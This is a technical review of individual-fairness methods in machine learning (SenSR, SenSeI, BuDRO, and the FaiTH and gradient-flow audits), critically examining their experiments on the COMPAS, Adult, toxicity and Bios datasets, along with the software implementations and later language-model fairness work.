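### A fixed radius and a shrinking one

Most of the literature on distributionally robust optimisation chooses the radius to allow for errors in the sample. For example, *A Distributionally Robust Approach to Fair Classification* (2020) trains a logistic regression against all distributions within a radius ρ of the sample, where ρ is meant to be large enough that the neighbourhood contains the true distribution with high confidence. In this method, two people who differ only in their sensitive attribute are a positive distance apart, which may be infinite. The distance measures how wrong the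 sample might be, so there is no reason to set it to zero for such a pair.

Larger samples are more accurate, so a radius of this kind should shrink as data accumulate. Xue and colleagues say that it usually shrinks in proportion to 1/n, whereas they keep ε fixed. If ε were 1/n in the example with merit scores, the gap would be

0.2 + 0.5/√n.

The merit term would be 0.05 for 100 people and 0.005 for 10,000. It falls at the same rate as sampling error, so the shrinking radius is a sensible allowance for that error. Under an ordinary metric there would be no free moves and no constant 0.2, so the whole gap would disappear and the trained model would approach the one that ordinary training chooses.

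The radius should not shrink as the sample grows, because an auditor who collected more data would then apply a laxer fairness standard. If a difference of two months' experience is too small to justify different treatment, it is too small whether the auditor has 100 records or 10,000. With ε fixed at 0.01, the gap is 0.25 at any sample size, apart from sampling error.

The fair transport cost also rules out the statistical interpretation because it assigns an infinite cost to changing a label, though none of these papers mentions this. If 30% of the people in a sample have the label 1, compared with 31% of the population, no finite ε brings the population inside the neighbourhood. Protection against sampling error has to come from a separate argument, such as the generalisation theorems or a confidence interval. Xue and colleagues also found that the error in the estimated gap can follow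 a different distribution when the radius is fixed than when it shrinks, so an auditor cannot simply use confidence intervals derived for shrinking radii.

### Choosing a value

The papers offer little advice on choosing ε. Xue and colleagues say only that it should be small, and Yurochkin and Sun use a grid search, which requires some other measure of fairness to identify the best setting. Making ε very small weakens the published guarantees, because their error terms grow as ε shrinks.

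One way to interpret ε is to start from a difference that everyone agrees is negligible. An employer might accept that three months of experience should hardly matter. If experience has a standard deviation of five years, three months is 0.05 standard deviations, so ε is 0.05² = 0.0025. Because ε limits only the average squared distance, this value still lets the auditor move one person in 400 by five years. An employer who objects to such long moves has to forbid them separately. The calculation is harder with many features because the squared distance adds up over all of them. If the auditor changes ten independent features at once, an ε of 0.0025 allows only about 0.016 standard deviations for each.

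Developers who use the software get even less guidance. The documentation in IBM's *inFairness.fairalgo.sensr module* describes the argument "eps" only as the ε parameter in the SenSR algorithm, with no default, units or typical range. AIF360, a larger toolkit that wraps the same code, repeats the description. The introductory example for inFairness sets eps to 0.001 and ρ to 1 without explaining either. The latest release listed on piwheels' *inFairness* page dates from April 2023.

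The code differs from the published methods in ways that affect what eps does. IBM's search for SenSeI has a single stage, which penalises distance under the fair metric from the start. It first shifts every feature at random by up to 0.1 in either direction. The average square of such a shift is about 0.0033, so a single feature that counts towards the distance is enough to put the starting point over a budget of 0.001. The search returns to within the budget only if λ is high enough.

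In IBM's *Source code for inFairness.fairalgo.sensr*, λ starts at 1 and changes after each batch of data by a step size times the difference between the average distance moved and eps. When nobody moves, λ falls by only the step size times eps. With eps at 0.001 and a step size of 1, λ therefore takes at least 1,000 batches to fall from 1 to 0, although it can rise much faster. The documentation makes this harder to follow by calling the step size the λ parameter.

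IBM's *Source code for inFairness.fairalgo.sensei* speeds up the adjustment by multiplying it by the ratio of the larger quantity to the smaller. Setting eps to zero then causes a division by zero, so a user must change the code to reproduce the published setting for toxic comments.

AIF360 includes a warning that the loss it reports on validation data contains the ordinary prediction loss but no fairness term. A developer who picks the ε with the lowest validation loss is therefore selecting for accuracy alone.

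The audit functions in IBM's *Auditors* take λ rather than ε, and the SenSeI version defaults to λ = 1. A fixed λ does not correspond to a fixed tolerance. Suppose a model's output changes by L for each unit of merit, and λ multiplies the squared change in merit. At λ = 1, the optimal move is L/2, which gives an average squared change of L²/4. The tolerance is then 0.0625 for a model with a slope of 0.5 and 1 for a model with a slope of 2. To test both at the same ε, the user has to adjust λ separately for each model until the average squared change found by the search equals ε.

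## Training experiments

Between 2019 and 2021, Mikhail Yurochkin and Yuekai Sun, with various co-authors, published three methods for training models to treat comparable people similarly: SenSR and SenSeI for neural networks, and BuDRO for decision trees. MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *SenSR* (2019), a summary by the inventors, calls SenSR the first practical algorithm for individual fairness and traces the idea to a reading group on adversarial robustness, which studies how to protect models against inputs altered to fool them.

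### SenSR: training on the altered data

SenSR trains the model on the auditor's altered data by repeating four steps:

1. Draw a batch of people, with equal numbers from each class.
2. Move each person to the counterpart with the highest loss, after deducting λ times the squared fair distance.
3. Update λ with the same feedback rule as in an audit.
4. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the moved people, who keep their original labels.

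For the earlier model that gives Emily 0.9 and Lakisha 0.6, step 2 changes the name on Emily's CV to Lakisha, and step 4 raises the estimate for the altered CV.

Yurochkin and colleagues first tested the method on sentiment prediction, where a classifier decides whether a word is positive or negative. They trained a small neural network on words such as "smart" and "anxiety", each represented by 300 numbers that reflect how people use the word. They then applied the network to 94 first names. A name has no sentiment, so a fair classifier should give every name the same score.

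The score is the logarithm of the odds that a word is positive. The race gap is the difference between the average scores of 49 white-sounding and 45 African-American-sounding names, and the gender gap compares 48 female names with 46 male ones. The cuisine gap compares the sentence "Let's go get Italian food" with the same sentence about Mexican food. The table gives averages over ten runs:

| Training method | Accuracy | Race gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap |
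|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Robust, with a Euclidean metric | 94% | 3.88 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Projection | 94% | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| SenSR | 94% | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| SenSR, metric built from the test names | 93% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

A race gap of 7.01 means the odds of a positive verdict were typically about 1,100 times higher for white-sounding names, compared with about 1.35 times higher with SenSR. Accuracy fell by one percentage point, which is no more than the variation between runs.

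The Euclidean method also trains against a worst case, but it penalizes the auditor for moving in any direction, including directions that separate one name from another. More than half of the race gap remained after this training, so the choice of metric clearly mattered.

Projection, a much simpler method, deletes the sensitive directions from the data and then trains the model in the ordinary way. It achieved about 90% of SenSR's reduction in the race gap and two-thirds of its reduction in the gender gap. SenSR probably did better because names also differ in directions that the estimated sensitive subspace leaves out. SenSR's tolerance of ε = 0.1 let the auditor move slightly in those directions too, which would have made the model less sensitive to them. A run with ε = 0 would have tested this explanation, but the paper does not report one.

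### Fairness over-fitting

Yurochkin and colleagues built the fair metric for the main SenSR run from about 11,000 names given to babies in New York City. Only 32 of the 94 test names were among them. This experiment is one of the more convincing in the series because most of the test names played no part in building the metric.

A second version used the 94 test names as the sensitive directions, to imitate an expert who lists the words that should be treated equally. The race gap fell further, to 0.11, but the cuisine gap was 1.11, compared with 0.23 for the main version. The paper calls this fairness over-fitting and warns that a metric based on very specific knowledge may not protect anything outside that knowledge.

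The gap of 0.11 is weak evidence because, under this metric, every test name lies entirely within the sensitive subspace. Projecting out that subspace would turn all 94 names into the zero vector and reduce the gap to zero, though the paper does not make this comparison. The evidence of over-fitting is also weak, since it comes from a single pair of sentences.

The more recent *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) uses the phrase for a different problem, namely whether group-fairness methods that look fair on their training data remain fair on new people. Each point in its graphs summarises 1,050 runs, which is a far more thorough test than one pair of sentences, but the paper does not address whether a metric covers the right kinds of change.

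### SenSeI: penalising changes in output

SenSeI changes two of SenSR's steps. In step 2, it looks for the counterpart whose output differs most from the person's own, again after subtracting a penalty for distance. In step 4, it reduces the ordinary loss on the unaltered data plus ρ times the change in output. If the model's estimates were 0.9 for Emily and 0.6 for Lakisha, SenSeI would train on Emily's real CV for accuracy and separately reduce the gap between the two estimates.

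Yurochkin and Sun compared it with SenSR and with counterfactual logit pairing, which Garg and colleagues proposed for text in 2018. Logit pairing takes a comment containing a word such as "gay", replaces the word with another chosen at random from a list, and penalises the difference between the model's raw scores, or logits, for the two versions. It doesn't require a fair metric or a search.

The first task was to detect toxic online comments. Yurochkin and Sun used a list of 50 identity words and measured prediction consistency, the share of comments containing one of these words for which the model reaches the same verdict with all 50. The second task was to predict which of 28 occupations a person has from a short online biography, using a dataset of 400,000 called Bios. There the test swapped male and female pronouns and names. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on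 each class, stops a model from scoring well by always choosing the commonest answer. The figures are averages over ten random splits of the data:

| Method | Toxicity: balanced accuracy | Toxicity: consistency | Bios: balanced accuracy | Bios: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | .807 | .621 | .842 | .942 |
| SenSR | .794 | .729 | .842 | .976 |
| Logit pairing | .795 | .763 | .841 | .974 |
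| SenSeI | .791 | .773 | .843 | .977 |

In the toxic-comment experiment, SenSeI reduced the share of comments whose classification changed under at least one of the 50 words from 38% to 23%, but lowered balanced accuracy by 1.6 points. Accuracy also became more even across nine identity groups, with the standard deviation falling from .081 to .052.

SenSeI's lead over logit pairing is one percentage point, which is too small to count as evidence that SenSeI is better, because the reported spread is more than four points for each method. If those spreads are standard deviations over ten independent runs, the standard error of the difference is about two points. SenSeI's lead over SenSR is 4.4 points, more than twice its standard error.

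Yurochkin and Sun argue that searching has an advantage over swapping words, because logit pairing can alter only comments that contain a word on its list, whereas SenSeI might also protect words it has never seen. Their experiment could have tested this, since each run gave the training methods a random 25 of the 50 words and used all 50 in the test. But they report a single figure for all 50 words, so the results do not show which method works better on new ones.

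On Bios, all the fair methods made the model more consistent without reducing its accuracy. Yurochkin and Sun suggest that ignoring gender can help a model avoid misleading links between gender and occupation. However, the test was easy because it swapped pronouns and names, and they had built the metric by swapping pronouns in the training biographies. SenSeI's lead over logit pairing is larger than the variation between runs, but it amounts to only three biographies in 1,000. A developer who can list the words to swap would therefore get nearly all of the benefit from logit pairing, which is simpler.

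### BuDRO: fair boosted trees

Many models for spreadsheet-like data use decision trees instead of neural networks. A tree sorts people into groups by a series of cut-offs, such as more than five years' experience, and gives everyone in a group the same score. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. SenSR cannot train such a model because it searches for counterparts with a higher loss by following the slope of the loss, which for trees is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the cut-offs.

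Vargo, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021), in *Individually Fair Gradient Boosting*, solve this by letting the auditor move people only to the features of somebody in the training data. Their method, BuDRO, does the following before adding each tree:

1. Calculate the loss for every combination of one person's features with another person's label.
2. Find the plan that raises the average loss most within the budget.
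3. Fit the next tree to the data as that plan rearranges them.

The transport plan depends only on the losses and the fair distances, so the model can have any number of discontinuities. Suppose the training data contain Emily with the label 1 and an otherwise identical Lakisha with the label 0, and the model gives them estimates of 0.9 and 0.2. Their logarithmic losses are 0.11 and 0.22. Swapping the names has no transport cost and raises the losses to 1.61 and 2.30. The next tree therefore learns from Lakisha's features with the label 1 and Emily's features with the label 0, which moves the two estimates closer together.

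A transport plan for n people has n² entries, about 1.3 billion for the 36,177 people in the largest training set. Vargo and colleagues use the dual to avoid solving for all of them at once. Training 200 trees on that dataset took 24 minutes with a graphics processor, while ordinary boosting took a little over three minutes to train 1,000 trees without one.

The restriction also weakens the search. If the model mistreats a kind of person absent from the training data, BuDRO cannot find the problem, whereas SenSR's search might. Vargo and colleagues prove that the resulting error shrinks, but only in proportion to n^(−1/(2d)), where n is the number of people in the training data and d is the number of dimensions the search has to cover. With d = 5, halving the error would take about 1,000 times as many people. Their theorem also assumes that the loss changes gradually with fair distance, as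 the 2020 theorem for SenSR did. A tree breaks that assumption wherever a cut-off separates people who are arbitrarily close, so the guarantee does not cover tree models, for which they designed BuDRO.

### Credit and reoffending

Vargo and colleagues tested BuDRO on three standard datasets, averaging over ten splits of each. The German credit data describe 1,000 people as good or bad credit risks, with age as the protected attribute. The consistency test changed the column for sex and marital status, which is related to age. BuDRO raised consistency from .920 to .974, while balanced accuracy fell from .723 to .715. Projection reached a consistency of .960 and a balanced accuracy of .698. Each test set has only 200 people, so the difference in consistency between BuDRO and projection is about three people.

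The COMPAS data cover 5,278 defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. Ordinary boosting gave the same prediction for 94.4% of defendants when the recorded gender changed and for 98.1% when the recorded race changed. BuDRO raised both figures to 100%, while accuracy fell from 67.7% to 65.2%. A neural network trained with SenSR had the same accuracy as BuDRO, and its figures were 97.7% for gender and 98.8% for race.

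The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because these tests change only the gender or race column and any model that never receives those columns automatically scores 100%. Projection should also have scored 100%, since the procedure that Vargo and colleagues describe removes both columns, but they report only about 87% for gender, so that baseline seems not to have been run as described. The group results are more informative. The typical difference in success rates fell from .180 to .099 between men and women, and from .215 to .125 between racial groups. Reweighing, a simple method that gives some training records more weight than others, reduced the racial difference further, to .069, but made individual predictions much less consistent.

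### One income dataset, three methods

The experiments on Adult include all three methods, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Spouse consistency is the share of people who get the same prediction whether their record lists them as a husband or a wife. Gender-and-race consistency is the share who get the same prediction under all four combinations of two genders and two races. The gender gap is the root mean square, over the two income classes, of the difference between men's and women's rates of correct prediction.

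| Model and training | Balanced accuracy | Spouse consistency | Gender-and-race consistency | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, ordinary | .829 | .848 | .865 | .179 |
| Neural network, projection | .827 | .868 | 1.000 | .145 |
| Neural network, SenSR | .789 | .934 | .984 | .068 |
| Neural network, SenSeI (ρ = 40) | .768 | .945 | .963 | .043 |
| Boosted trees, ordinary | .844 | .942 | .913 | .166 |
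| Boosted trees, projection | .787 | .881 | 1.000 | .069 |
| Boosted trees, BuDRO | .815 | .944 | .957 | .114 |

The SenSR row in all three papers comes from the same ten runs, because the later papers copied the results. With SenSR, the number of people whose prediction depended on the word "husband" or "wife" fell from about 1,370 to 600 in a test set of about 9,000. Balanced accuracy fell by four percentage points.

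Yurochkin and colleagues present the spouse result as evidence that SenSR generalises, because their sensitive directions do not directly use the husband and wife columns. Vargo and colleagues weaken this evidence by pointing out that the sensitive direction that predicts gender from the other features puts heavy weight on those two columns. A husband and an otherwise identical wife are therefore close under the metric, and the test resembles the changes used in training. However, projection removes that direction entirely and reaches only .868 on this test, so SenSR does more than ignore the direction.

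A bigger doubt is that ordinary boosted trees, with no fairness training, scored .942 on spouse consistency, about the same as SenSR and BuDRO, and had the highest accuracy in the table. Switching from a neural network to trees improved spouse consistency about as much as SenSR did. BuDRO's main gains over ordinary boosting were in gender-and-race consistency and the gender gap, with a loss of 2.9 points of balanced accuracy.

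SenSeI has the smallest gender gap but the lowest accuracy, and its gender-and-race consistency is lower than SenSR's. Comparing methods at different accuracies can mislead, because a model that makes the same prediction for everybody has perfect consistency, no gender gap and a balanced accuracy of 50%. Vargo and colleagues therefore also compared boosting methods at equal accuracy. At every accuracy level that projection could reach, BuDRO matched projection's gender gap and had better spouse consistency.

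Their tuning probably favours BuDRO, though. They chose its settings after studying fairness and accuracy on ten test splits, but tuned ordinary boosting and projection for accuracy alone. They then measured the final results on ten new splits of the same dataset, which must contain many of the same people as the first ten.

Yurochkin and Sun leave logit pairing out of the table because, they say, it is unclear how to define counterfactual versions of people in Adult. But the consistency tests already use some. A developer could penalise changes in output when the recorded race or gender changes, and keep the husband-and-wife test for evaluation. Including this baseline would have shown whether the search is worth its extra complexity on this kind of data.

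### What the consistency tests measure

A consistency test, like an audit that only swaps names, checks only changes that the researchers chose in advance. It also ignores score differences that don't change the decision. The results tables for SenSR, SenSeI and BuDRO don't include the fairness gap or R(h) on test data, so the experiments do not show that any trained model satisfies distributionally robust fairness for a stated ε and δ. Vargo and colleagues say they avoided the training metric because testing with it would favour methods trained with it. That is a good reason to report consistency, but it would have been useful to report the fairness gap or R(h) too.

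Some altered records are also self-contradictory. The spouse test changes the relationship column but leaves sex and marital status alone, so a man who has never married can be listed as a wife. Vargo and colleagues concede that it is debatable whether changing only someone's gender produces an equivalent person.

Researchers still use such tests, though some now add more realistic ones. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) creates two counterfactuals for each record. The first changes only the sensitive attribute and ignores its effects on other features. In the second, a language model also changes the features that the attribute could plausibly have influenced. The researchers discard records for which the model produces no valid answer. The second counterfactual depends on the language model's causal assumptions, but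 it is more likely to describe a person who could exist.

### Tests by other researchers

Yurochkin and Sun co-wrote all three papers and a fourth, *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020), which retrained SenSR on Adult with a metric learned in a different way. The new version beat the original in almost every respect. This supports the training method, but also means the original figures depended on a metric that was easy to improve.

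Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022) tested SenSR independently in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*. They trained small networks on Adult, German credit and two other datasets, and calculated a guaranteed limit on how much the output could differ between any two people within a fair distance of 0.2. They compared SenSR with removing the sensitive columns and with their own training method, which uses mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation technique, to find the worst counterpart of each training example.

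SenSR gave significantly better limits than removing the columns on all four datasets. Balanced accuracy rose slightly, whereas it fell four points in the original Adult experiment. But for networks with more than one hidden layer, the exact method's limits were on average about 28,000 times better than SenSR's and 79,000 times better than those from removing the columns. Dividing these averages gives only a rough comparison, but it suggests that SenSR improved the limit by a factor of only about three. The exact method took about three hours to train a model.

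Benussi and colleagues attribute the difference to SenSR's approximate search, which is not guaranteed to find the worst case. But the search is not the only thing that differs in their comparison. Their method penalises differences in output directly, as SenSeI does, whereas SenSR trains on the loss. They also measured success by the worst pair of people anywhere, while SenSR's criterion is an average over the data. A comparison with SenSeI would have isolated the effect of the search better.

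Later work has moved towards guarantees that hold for every input. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) starts with a network that a checking program has proved fair and allows only updates that keep it fair. Fairness here means that changing the sensitive attribute alone never changes the prediction. This is stricter than a bound on the average violation, but a network that doesn't take that attribute as an input satisfies it automatically, however much it relies on postcode or marital status. SenSR and SenSeI are designed to limit the influence of such features.

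*Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) uses Adult, German credit and COMPAS, the same three datasets on which Vargo and colleagues tested BuDRO. However, its fairness measures compare only group rates, so its results cannot show whether newer boosting methods treat comparable individuals more alike than BuDRO does.

### Language models

The toxicity and biography experiments used language models only to turn text into numbers for a small classifier. Newer studies train or test the language models themselves. They mostly follow logit pairing, using fixed swaps without a search under a fair metric.

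The benefits of such swaps do not always carry over to a new task. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) trained classifiers on counterfactual versions of Dutch sentences and measured how much the classifiers' outputs changed with the identity terms. Every version of the training made outputs more stable for non-toxic sentences and less stable for toxic ones. On sentences built from templates, the retrained models were less fair than the original in every category except age, where they matched it.

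Systems that write whole answers raise a further difficulty because they give no single score to compare. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, during work at Meta. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference matters for a correct answer. The labels serve as a fair metric for individual pairs, with distance zero when the difference is irrelevant.

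In initial experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that a second "reward model" scores highly, improved answers overall but widened the differences in answer quality between demographic groups. Part of the problem was the reward model, which gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a white person or a man.

One of their remedies compares the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts, much as logit pairing compares scores. This also penalises harmless differences such as pronouns. A more refined version works on the quality of whole answers. Take two prompts that differ only in whether the patient is a woman or a man:

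1. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. Fixed rules rewrite the answers about the man so that they refer to a woman.
3. The reward model scores both sets of answers under the woman's prompt.
4. Training penalises the squared difference between the two average scores.

The comparison is then repeated under the man's prompt. Each comparison scores both sets of answers under the same prompt, so a difference cannot arise solely because the reward model scores every answer to one prompt higher. Demir and colleagues report that their methods reduced demographic differences while preserving overall answer quality, and that the models still adapted when race or gender was relevant.

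Equal average scores are a weaker requirement than equal treatment. If the model advises women to rest and men to see a specialist, and the reward model rates both answers equally, the penalty is zero. The training covers only race and gender, because the prompt pairs differ only in those. SenSeI's search could in principle find harmful changes that nobody had listed, but it searches over lists of numbers that represent texts, and a list it finds may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

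## Statistical audits of trained models

An auditor can measure the fairness gap that the training experiments left out, but her estimate depends on who is in her sample. If she finds a gap of 0.06 and the violation bound δ is 0.05, the model may be unfair, or she may have drawn an unrepresentative sample. A statistical test limits the false-alarm rate, which is the probability of rejecting a model whose gap in the population is within the bound, usually to 5%.

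Xue and colleagues published a statistical test for auditing trained models in 2020 and named its statistic FaiTH, for Fair Transport Hypothesis. They argued that investigators who compared a model's error rates between groups could not tell whether the differences were systematic or due to chance.

### The fairness gap as a test statistic

FaiTH is the fairness gap in the sample. The test requires a finite list of K kinds of people, such as every combination of race, sex, age band and type of charge. The auditor gets the model's prediction for each kind, works out the losses and transport costs, and solves the linear programme described earlier. She doesn't need to see inside the model. Because the list is finite, she can find the exact optimum.

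The sample affects the result only through the share fₖ of people of each kind. In these terms, the dual problem is

gap = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + Σₖ fₖvₖ(λ) },

where vₖ(λ) is the largest net gain in loss from moving a person of kind k at price λ. For any fixed λ, the expression in braces is a weighted sum of the shares, so its sampling error follows a bell curve in large samples. If only one price is optimal for the population, the error in the gap follows the same curve. If several prices tie, the error in the gap is the lowest of the errors at the tied prices, and its distribution is not a bell curve.

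The earlier example of four applicants shows how a tie can arise. Suppose that they now stand for four kinds of people, each a quarter of the population, and that the tolerance is 0.0025. This is exactly enough to move everyone of the first kind, so the gap is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, and every price from 15 to 60 is optimal. The share of the first kind in a sample will differ slightly from 25%:

- If it is higher, the budget still moves only 25% of the total weight, so the gap stays at 0.15.
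- If it is lower, the auditor moves everyone of the first kind and spends the rest of the budget on the second kind, which adds less loss per unit of cost. A share of 24% gives a gap of 0.1455.

The gap in the sample is therefore exactly right about half the time, too low the rest of the time, and never too high.

Such ties make the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate sampling error, unreliable. The auditor draws n people from her sample at random, with replacement, recalculates the gap, and repeats this many times. The spread of the new gaps around the sample gap estimates how far sample gaps fall from the true one. But suppose the share of the first kind in her sample is one standard error above 25%. Only about 16% of the new draws will have a share below 25%, although half of all real samples do. More data would not help, because the sample's distance from 25% shrinks at the same rate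 as the variation between draws.

Xue and colleagues use two replacements and prove that both work in large samples. The m-out-of-n bootstrap draws only m people each time. Smaller draws vary more, so the sample's distance from 25% matters less. Their rule of thumb is m = 2√n, or 80 people from a sample of 1,600. About 41% of draws in the example would then fall below 25%, and this figure approaches 50% as the sample grows. The numerical bootstrap adds random errors larger than the real sampling errors directly to the shares, then scales the resulting change in the gap back down.

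Either method gives a lower confidence limit for the gap in the population, and the auditor rejects the model if this limit is above δ. In large samples, the probability of rejecting a model that meets the bound is at most 5%. If the true gap exceeds δ, the probability of rejection approaches 1 as the sample grows.

A pass is weaker evidence than a rejection, because the test's null hypothesis is that the model is fair. With few records, the confidence interval is wide and an unfair model can easily pass. An auditor who wants evidence of fairness should instead require the upper confidence limit to be below δ.

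### The COMPAS audit

Xue and colleagues applied the test to a logistic regression that they had trained on the COMPAS dataset, although they describe the result as revealing biases in the commercial COMPAS tool. They used 70% of the records for training and 30% for the audit, and repeated the experiment 50 times. The loss was 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Two people who differed only in race or gender were at distance zero, and all other pairs were infinitely far apart. The violation bound was 0.0365.

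They also audited three methods for reducing differences between groups, and a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which pushes the weights of less useful features to zero. The table gives averages over the 50 runs. The last column shows the size of the gap between groups' rates of favourable predictions.

| Model | Fairness gap | 95% interval | Accuracy | Group difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
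| Logistic regression | .06 | .05 to .07 | .67 | .26 |
| Adversarial debiasing | .18 | .16 to .20 | .65 | .08 |
| Reweighting | .15 | .13 to .17 | .66 | .06 |
| Fair representations | .07 | .06 to .08 | .66 | .13 |
| L1-regularised regression | .02 | .01 to .02 | .66 | .22 |

The ordinary logistic regression fails the audit because its lower limit of .05 is above .0365. The unfair map showed that the regression favoured white women and treated Black men worst, which agrees with an earlier analysis of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica.

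Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict protected attributes from the first model's output, and trains the first model to make this difficult. It reduced the group difference from .26 to .08 but tripled the fairness gap. Reweighting had a similar effect, and Xue and colleagues found that reweighting gave race a large weight in the model. This can happen when, for example, defendants of one race have more recorded offences on average. A model can equalise the group rates by lowering the predicted risk for that race, but then two defendants of different races with identical records get different predictions.

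Since every move was either free or forbidden, ε played no part, and the gap was the share of people whom the model classified correctly but would have misclassified if their race or gender had been different. Ties cannot arise in a share of this kind, so a textbook formula for percentages would have been enough, though the paper does not mention this. For a gap of .06 and about 1,600 people, which is 30% of the version of COMPAS used to test BuDRO, the formula gives an interval from .048 to .072. This matches the published interval after rounding. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well the special bootstrap methods work when they are needed.

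The gap can also fail to reflect harm to the people the model treats badly, as in the earlier sample of applicants called Lakisha. If the model wrongly predicts that a Black man will reoffend, his loss is already 1, so the auditor cannot raise it by moving his data point.

The L1-regularised model was the only one to pass, and its upper limit was below .0365 too. Xue and colleagues chose its penalty strength on separate validation data, taking the most accurate model that passed the test there. In the run they describe in detail, the chosen model ignored gender but still used race. Removing both columns would have guaranteed a gap of zero under this metric, but they do not report that comparison.

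### A test for continuous features

When features such as age or income can take any value, the auditor cannot compare every possible counterpart. For a neural network she also can't be sure that a search has found the worst one. Maity and colleagues dealt with this in 2021 by testing the result of a particular search instead of the true maximum. For each person in the audit data:

1. Start from the person's real features.
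2. Take a small step in the direction that most rapidly increases the loss minus λ times the squared fair distance.
3. Stop after a fixed number of steps.
4. Divide the loss at the end point by the original loss.

As the steps become very small, the path approaches a smooth curve called a gradient flow. The procedure is completely fixed in advance, so each person contributes one loss ratio, and ordinary statistics for averages apply, provided that the audit data played no part in training the model. If S is the average ratio among n people and V is its standard deviation, the test statistic is

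T = S − 1.645 V/√n.

T is a lower confidence limit for the average ratio, and the auditor rejects the model if T is above 1.25. With 100 people and an average ratio of 1.5, the model fails if the standard deviation is 1 (T is about 1.34) but passes if it is 2 (T is about 1.17). People whose original loss is close to zero can have very large ratios, which increase V and make violations harder to detect, as Maity and colleagues acknowledge.

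The audit also has a version based on whether decisions are right or wrong. It divides the error rate at the end points by the original error rate, because a ratio for each person would require dividing by zero whenever the original prediction was right.

Both versions need the model's gradients, which measure how its loss changes with each feature. Maity and colleagues therefore recommend the test mainly to auditors inside the organisation that owns the model. They also fix λ rather than the tolerance ε, so the test does not check the fairness gap at any stated ε.

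### What a short search can miss

The limit on false alarms holds however many steps the search takes. A short search can miss an unfair model, however, so Maity and colleagues recommend searching for as long as the computing budget allows. In their experiment on the Adult income data, the auditor rejected the unfair models only when the search was long enough.

A simulation in the same paper shows how large a violation a search can miss. The data form two groups whose centres are three units apart in a direction that the fair metric ignores. Maity and colleagues audited many logistic regressions and found that the test accepted those with a coefficient below about 1.5 in that direction. They say only that the seriousness of such a violation depends on the problem.

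In this example it would be very serious. With a coefficient of 1.2, the odds of a positive prediction are about 37 times higher at the centre of one group than at the matching point in the other. The search does not find this because, with the step sizes given in the paper, it can move a point by at most about 0.5 units in that direction, a sixth of the distance between the groups, even though the metric assigns zero distance to the whole move. (Neither calculation is in the paper.)

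### The Adult audit

For the Adult data, Maity and colleagues used 500 steps and set λ to 50. They tested four neural networks on ten random splits of the data, training on 80% of the people and leaving race and gender out of the features. One network had ordinary training, one used projection, one used Reductions, which trains a model to have similar error rates in each group, and one used SenSR. The gender difference in the table is the average of two differences between men and women, one in correct positive predictions and the other in incorrect positive predictions.

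| Training | Balanced accuracy | Gender difference | T, loss ratio | Rejections in 10 runs | T, error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | .817 | .151 | 3.68 | 10 | 2.26 |
| Projection | .825 | .147 | 1.66 | 9 | 1.80 |
| Reductions | .800 | .001 | 5.71 | 10 | 3.28 |
| SenSR | .765 | .074 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.08 |

These results provide some of the evidence missing from the original SenSR experiments, because they show how a trained model responds to a search on new people. SenSR passed every time, though it lost about five points of balanced accuracy. But it had an advantage, because it trains models to resist this type of search under a metric built in the same way. Maity and colleagues estimated the metric separately from the training and test data, but both sets came from the same source.

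Reductions almost removed the gender difference while increasing unequal treatment of comparable people. The loss ratio is weak evidence of this increase, because its standard deviation across runs was more than 2 for both Reductions and ordinary training. The error ratio is stronger evidence, because it rose from 2.26 to 3.28 with a standard deviation of about 0.35 for each method.

When Maity and colleagues repeated the study on COMPAS, however, Reductions lowered the loss-ratio statistic from 2.39 to 1.76, although the model still failed in every run. Reducing differences between groups can therefore make individual treatment more or less equal, depending on the method and the data.

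Outside researchers later used the gradient-flow search as a comparison method. In *fAux*, Castiglione, Wu and colleagues (2022) warn that searches of this kind can be unstable and can produce records unlike those of any real person. They also warn that tests based on a fair metric can have low precision, meaning that many of the cases they flag are not unfair. Their own test trains a second model to predict the protected attribute from the other features. It flags a person if the changes that most affect this prediction also strongly affect the output of the model under audit. This test needs no fair metric, but the auditor has to trust the second model instead.

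### Two borrowed thresholds

Both tests control false alarms relative to a threshold that the auditor chooses, so the guarantee is only as meaningful as that choice. Xue and colleagues wanted their threshold, δ, to match the rate of miscarriages of justice. They used 0.0365, a figure from Wikipedia that is the midpoint of several estimates of the proportion of US prisoners who are innocent.

That proportion is the share of prisoners whom courts wrongly convicted, whereas the fairness gap is the share of defendants whose correct prediction depends on their race or gender. Even if the two were comparable, courts try to reduce wrongful convictions, so it is hard to see why their rate should set an acceptable level of unequal treatment. The exact number did not affect the average verdicts, though. With any bound from .02 to just below .05, the ordinary logistic regression would still have failed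 and the L1-regularised one would still have passed.

Maity and colleagues based their threshold on the four-fifths rule in American employment guidelines. Under this rule, the selection rate for each racial, sex or ethnic group should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. They took the reciprocal of four-fifths, 5/4, and allowed the loss to rise to at most 1.25 times its original value.

But the legal rule compares rates of success, not measures of failure such as a loss. If an employer selects 95% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of selection rates is about .95, which is comfortably within the rule, but the rejection rates are 5% and 10%, a ratio of 2. The rule therefore gives no direct support for a limit of 1.25 on the ratio of losses or errors.

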